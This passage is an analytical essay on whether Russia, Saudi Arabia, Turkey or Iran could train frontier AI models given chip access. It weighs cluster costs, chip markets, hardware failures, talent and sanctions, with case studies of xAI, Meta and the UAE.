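Real progress is less smooth than this. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, describes cycles in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, then the others work out how it was done and narrow the gap. A state would look most successful at the end of a cycle, just before the next jump. Even if it understood a new method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would also be training models during that time.

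## Whether money would be enough if chips were available

A state that copies other developers' work can stay about a year behind the frontier for less than $1 billion a year. It is tempting to blame the rest of the gap on export controls, and to assume that Russia or Iran would build a frontier model if somebody sold them the chips. For money to be enough in that case, five things would have to be true:

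1. The state can pay for several years of work in hard currency.
2. Sellers will supply it with enough chips.
3. Money can turn those chips into a working cluster before the frontier moves on.
4. The state can hire people who know how to train frontier models, or rediscover what they know.
5. It can keep raising its spending as the leaders raise theirs.

If all five conditions hold, the gap should close. A state that wants to match last year's best model only once does not need the fifth.

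Money is the easiest condition to meet for one serious attempt. Over three years, a state would spend $10 billion on the reference cluster, about $0.4 billion on electricity and $6 billion on 2,000 staff paid an average of $1 million a year. That averages about $5.5 billion a year, or 3% of Russia's 2025 military spending, 7% of Saudi Arabia's, 18% of Turkey's and 74% of Iran's. The state would have to pay most of it in hard currency, including the salaries of staff recruited abroad.

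### What "available" would have to mean

"Available" could mean that selling the chips is legal or that a seller has them in stock. A state also needs spare parts, software updates and technical help for years after the sale, which the seller may not provide.

Legal permission usually covers a limited number of chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 88,000 each, or 30% of the reference cluster. Permission can also shrink. EconoTimes reported that in late November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries because Washington was worried about Chinese access. The hold affected every buyer in those countries.

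World production is easily large enough to supply the reference cluster. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled during that year. The cluster's 290,000 are 1.5% of all those sold, or about eight days of average production in 2025.

Other buyers have already claimed most of the supply. Only 12 to 16 million of those chips were running at the end of 2025, because installation takes months. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's stock, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used nearly 4 million H100-equivalents. If a tenth of the running chips came up for rent in a year, which is a guess, the reference cluster would take 18–24% of them.

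That market was tight in the spring of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. SemiAnalysis asked cloud companies for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and half of the companies had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. The reference cluster is 4,500 times as large as a 64-GPU request.

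Prices kept rising after that. EconoTimes put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, which would raise the cost of the reference run to $2.1 billion. The newer B200 cost $6.75 an hour in early September, according to 정, and $9.52 at the end of November, though the two figures may come from different indexes.

A rich customer can still get a large block of chips. SemiAnalysis describes four- and five-year contracts for 100 megawatts each, enough for about 48,000 GB300s, so two or three such contracts would match the reference cluster. Some customers have agreed to pay more than 20% in advance, which on a five-year, $15 billion lease would be over $3 billion before training began. Sellers can also choose their customers during a shortage, and a ministry that has never built a model is a less attractive customer than Anthropic.

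Spare parts and support matter because large clusters break down often. Meta reported that its 2024 training run for Llama 3, on about 16,000 H100s, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 290,000 H100s would stop about every ten minutes. A cluster of 115,000 B300s would stop about every 26 minutes if the chips were equally reliable. If each restart took ten minutes, the B300 cluster would lose more than a quarter of its time.

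Meta lost less than 10% of its training time to interruptions because its engineers had automated most of the recovery. Russia or Iran might get a shipment of chips through middlemen, but either country would have to do this work without Nvidia's help, and its cluster would shrink as parts failed. Access to chips would therefore be much less useful if it covered only the first delivery.

### Getting a cluster running in time

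Epoch AI assumes that, once a building has its roof, the owner needs another 150 days to fit it out, install the racks and connect the network. More money shortens this only a little. If a state started now and built as fast as the American companies, its cluster would start running between August 2027 and the middle of 2028.

If leading runs keep growing fivefold a year, by then they will be three to eleven times the size of the reference run. To match the best model of 2028, a state would have to order a cluster large enough for that year's runs. The cluster would need several times as many H100-equivalents and would cost well over $10 billion, unless newer chips provided much more computing per dollar.

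After the hardware arrived, a state would also need software to train and run models on it. The company that built Colossus 1 and 2 recently spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training, reinforcement learning and serving users, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). It already had three years' experience training large models, and it borrowed engineers who had written software for SpaceX's satellites and rockets. A state without such experience or engineers should expect its first large run to go badly.

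### Hiring people who have done it before

Published papers explain a model's design and outline its training. They seldom give the exact mixture of data, the settings that stay stable when a run gets a hundred times larger, or the tasks for reinforcement learning, and they hardly ever report failed ideas. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, says that a developer has to run experiments to be sure of its methods before it spends heavily on a large run. The results of those experiments make up much of what outsiders don't know.

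Few people have this knowledge first-hand. Many of GPT-4's 284 listed contributors did not help run the training. If each of the five best-equipped developers has 20 to 50 people who have been responsible for a major part of a frontier run, that makes 100 to 250 people, plus some in China with experience of smaller runs. These numbers are guesses, but the total is probably not in the thousands.

In 2025, Meta offered a few such people more than $200 million each over several years, according to press reports. It also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, in a deal that brought Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to Meta. A state that hired 50 people at $50 million a year each would pay $2.5 billion annually. That is 3% of Saudi Arabia's military spending and 8% of Turkey's, so the Saudi government could afford it.

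Leading AI researchers might not join a new laboratory. Many are already rich, and they can choose employers with the best colleagues and the most chips, both of which a new laboratory lacks at first. Saudi Arabia could probably attract some of them with a large cluster and the freedom to direct their own work. Turkey has a strong diaspora, including Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of Google DeepMind who studied in Ankara, but people at that level would give up a great deal by going home.

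For Russia and Iran, the law gets in the way as well:

- American sanctions forbid US citizens and permanent residents to provide services to Iran without a licence, wherever they live. A deliberate violation can mean up to 20 years in prison.
- The rules on Russia are narrower. Americans may not deal with Sberbank, the largest Russian AI developer, and since 2024 they may not provide IT consulting or design services to anyone in the country.
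- People with no American status are freer to work in either country, but they risk their access to American employers, visas and banks afterwards.

Permission to buy chips would not change any of these rules. Russia has also been losing IT specialists. Its digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 of them, a tenth of the total, had left that year and not come back.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a developer doesn't need Silicon Valley veterans. Researchers at the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the people behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. The company released its V3 model within two years of its founding. But it inherited a skilled team and thousands of chips from its parent hedge fund, and it could recruit from Chinese universities, which train far more AI researchers than the universities of all four states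 combined.

A state can also rediscover the know-how by repeating the experiments. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on computing other than final training runs. Repeating that work would cost less now because many of the results have since leaked or been published, but the state would end up knowing roughly what OpenAI knew two years ago.

### If AI systems do the research

A state may soon need fewer experts, because AI systems now do part of the work at the leading developers. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), for example, describes how a developer used Grok 4.5 to improve a stage of its successor's training.

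A state could give a downloaded model similar jobs, such as writing and testing the cluster's software, looking for the cause of a crash, or running small experiments overnight. This would help a new team a lot with problems that others have already solved and described, which take up much of a beginner's time.

Using AI to speed up research would help the leading developers too, and probably more. They can use a new model internally before anyone else gets it, while a state that relies on open-weight models works with models that are about four months older on average. The leaders' models can also draw on years of unpublished results and test far more ideas. If AI doubles a state's research output and triples OpenAI's, the state falls further behind even though it works faster than before.

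Renting the best closed models would narrow that difference, but Russia and Iran can't rely on American suppliers, and the June 2026 order cut off even allies. The computing for AI-driven research at Anthropic's scale also costs about $3 billion a year, a tenth of Turkey's military spending.

AI research assistants make last year's model cheaper to build. They would help a state catch up with the frontier only if progress there slowed while followers still had easy gains to make. That could happen if, for example, the leaders ran out of chips or useful experiments, but there is little sign of it yet.

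### Raising the spending every year

Fast growth at the frontier gives a newcomer one advantage that late entrants in steel or aircraft engines lack. If a leader triples its stock of chips every year, two-thirds of its chips are always less than a year old. A newcomer that matched the leader's purchases would have 67% as many chips after one year and 89% after two, so even twenty years of earlier investment by the leader would hardly matter.

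The purchases themselves would be hard to afford. In the slower of the two cases for 2027, a leading developer's research computing would cost $43–51 billion that year. If that cost kept growing 1.7-fold annually, the total for 2027 to 2029 would be about $240–285 billion. That is more than half of Saudi Arabia's foreign reserves, and more than half of the reserves Russia can still use. It is also at least eight years of Turkish military spending at the 2025 level, and more than two-thirds of Iran's annual GDP.

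If growth slowed further, this condition would be easier to meet, but a newcomer would take longer to catch up because the leaders' older chips would stay useful and make up a larger share of the total.

### xAI: from nothing to the frontier, and back again

xAI is the best evidence that a newcomer with enough money can reach the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023 with eleven others, several of them from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Grok 4 followed 28 months later. It came from the largest known training run and briefly led the index of Artificial Analysis.

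Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, and added that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." A month after xAI released Grok 4, GPT-5 matched it with a much smaller training run.

Staying at the frontier proved harder. In May 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a cluster that had made up nearly half of xAI's computing power at the end of 2025. The deal suggests that xAI was probably not short of chips. It may also suggest that xAI did not know how to use them to build a better model than its rivals', although the rent alone was a good enough reason for the deal.

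Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) traces a quick recovery:

| Model | Score on the index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 38 |
| Grok 4.5 (July) | 56 |
| Grok 4.6 (August) | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 |

(These scores are not comparable with those from November, when 60 was the top score. Artificial Analysis seems to have changed the scale in between.)

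By then SpaceX had taken over the company, renamed it SpaceXAI, raised $75 billion in what was then the largest share sale on record, and bought Cursor, an American maker of programming tools. Grok 4.5 was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, as Moon reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). An American company, at least, could evidently buy know-how.

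The lead changed hands again within weeks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the September model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on electrical engineering, by 64% to 56%, but lost on long tasks in a computer terminal, by 38% to 58%. In November Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, 凤凰网 reported. Grok 5, planned for the first quarter of 2026, has still not been released. SpaceXAI has also agreed to provide Anthropic with about 325,000 Nvidia chips, more than the reference cluster would need.

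xAI's experience shows that money can buy chips, a cluster and a good team within about two years. It is weaker evidence that the same money can keep a developer level with the best. None of the four states could easily repeat even the initial build-up, since Musk recruited in California, bought directly from Nvidia and built in Tennessee without any government blocking him.

### Meta: chips without the lead

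People often say that Meta has more chips than OpenAI and still trails it. This is true of the whole company, which owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world's total. But Meta needs many of them to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The fairer comparison is between the laboratories, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each was using in December 2025:

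| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Meta's laboratory probably had fewer chips than OpenAI, but it still had over three times as many as the reference cluster, and the interval for its chip count overlaps almost entirely with Anthropic's. By August 2026 Anthropic had the two highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index, while Meta had none among the leaders it named. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored just below Grok 4.6 with far less hardware.

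Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025, and Meta postponed the largest version. The hiring campaign followed, with Mark Zuckerberg personally recruiting researchers. More than a year later, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI still make the strongest public models. Meta's new team may yet catch up, since a year is not long for a new group to build a model and learn from it.

Meta's case is the clearest evidence that chips and pay are not enough. Meta had both, had years of experience in training large models, and could legally hire almost anyone. A Turkish or Saudi laboratory would start with less of all of these. The comparison may still be a little unfair to newcomers, because Meta had to reorganise an existing business and a new state laboratory would not.

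### The United Arab Emirates: money spent elsewhere

The Emirates have reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In theory, that would buy almost fifteen reference clusters, which is several times what the condition about money requires.

The country's best-known model, Falcon 180B, came before most of that spending. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi released it in September 2023. It led a popular ranking of open models at the time and fell somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ability. Its training took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's. Later Falcon models were much smaller. In 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and G42 presented K2 Think, a reasoning model that started from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

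The Emirates never tried a training run of frontier size, so their experience does not show that one would fail. Much of the $148 billion went into other people's companies and into data centres for foreign customers. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI uses the first chips at Stargate UAE. The Emirati government had plenty of money but evidently thought it better to invest in the leading companies than to compete with them.

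To buy American chips, the Emirates also had to accept American export conditions and limits on their cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia could accept a similar deal and in part already has. Turkey perhaps could too, but Russia and Iran could not without changing their foreign policy.

### How much the know-how is worth

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state can build last year's model but cannot keep pace, because spending at the frontier compounds every year and a state without a research workforce cannot hire one on a national scale.

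The cost figures support what they say about spending. But they offer no measurement to support what they say about know-how, and some of their own evidence weighs against it. They argue that controls on knowledge weaken over time because experts move to whichever country offers the greatest rewards. They also cite an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, and good engineers who stay in Turkey, for example, are easier for Turkish laboratories to hire.

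A Google memo leaked in 2023 took the opposite view. According to its title, neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning something that would stop a rival from overtaking it. The best case for this view today is roughly that if a state could buy the chips, it would have bought most of what matters. New methods reach competitors within months, as reasoning models did after o1. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computation, which leaves little for secret methods to explain. Most of the leaders' chips are new, so a rich buyer can match their hardware quickly. xAI did all this in 28 months.

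The argument is probably right that secrets alone would not keep a well-run newcomer out for long. But Mertens and colleagues studied developers that already had competent teams, so their result can't show what a beginner would get from the same chips. A developer seems to need both chips and skill. Meta and Anthropic had similar amounts of computing and got very different results. Kimi K3 also suggests that skill matters, since Moonshot had the people but lacked the chips. However, American limits on chips are now hurting Moonshot. EconoTimes reported in November that its next model might take 12 months or more instead of six, and that Z.ai's might slip into 2027.

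The "no moat" view is also about reaching the frontier, and it is much less useful to a state that wants to stay there. Anthropic pays for most of its research with customer revenue. Even with equally good researchers, a state would have to raise more in taxes each year than Anthropic needs beyond that revenue.

### What each state could do with the chips

The verdicts below assume that chips are "available" in the most generous sense, meaning that a state can buy them legally, get them immediately, and receive parts and support for several years. They apply to a project that starts now and has until about 2029. "Best of the day" means matching the best model that exists when the state finishes its own, since today's best model will be old by then.

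| | Last year's best | Best of the day, once | Keeping pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | likely | unlikely | no |
| Saudi Arabia | likely | possible, but less than even odds | no |
| Turkey | better than even odds | very unlikely | no |
| Iran | doubtful | no | no |

Saudi Arabia has the best chance of completing one successful frontier training run. It can pay for a cluster several times the reference size, it is allowed to hire Americans, and it already has a company that builds data centres. It would have to recruit nearly all of its senior researchers abroad and give them the chips that HUMAIN now intends to rent out. It could also pay for research at the scale of a leading AI company for a year or two, but no longer, and this would take a painful amount from its reserves.

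Russia has more experience. Sberbank and Yandex have trained language models from scratch for years, and either could probably build a model as good as last year's best with enough good hardware. To go further, Russia would need people it can't get because of sanctions, the war and emigration. Its budget is large enough for one big attempt, but to keep pace with the leaders it would have to spend 21–25% of its 2027 military budget on research computing alone, even if their spending slowed down, and that share would keep rising.

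Turkey could stay a year behind the best models for 2–3% of its military budget if it found a capable team, but whether it could is the main doubt. Trying to train the best model of the day would require a cluster costing well over the $10 billion reference figure, and the government would probably get only one attempt.

Training even last year's model would take 6–12% of Iran's official military spending, in foreign currency that the government also needs for food and weapons. Iran has good universities, but many of their best graduates leave. It would do better to download a Chinese model and adapt it, which it can do today with a few hundred chips.
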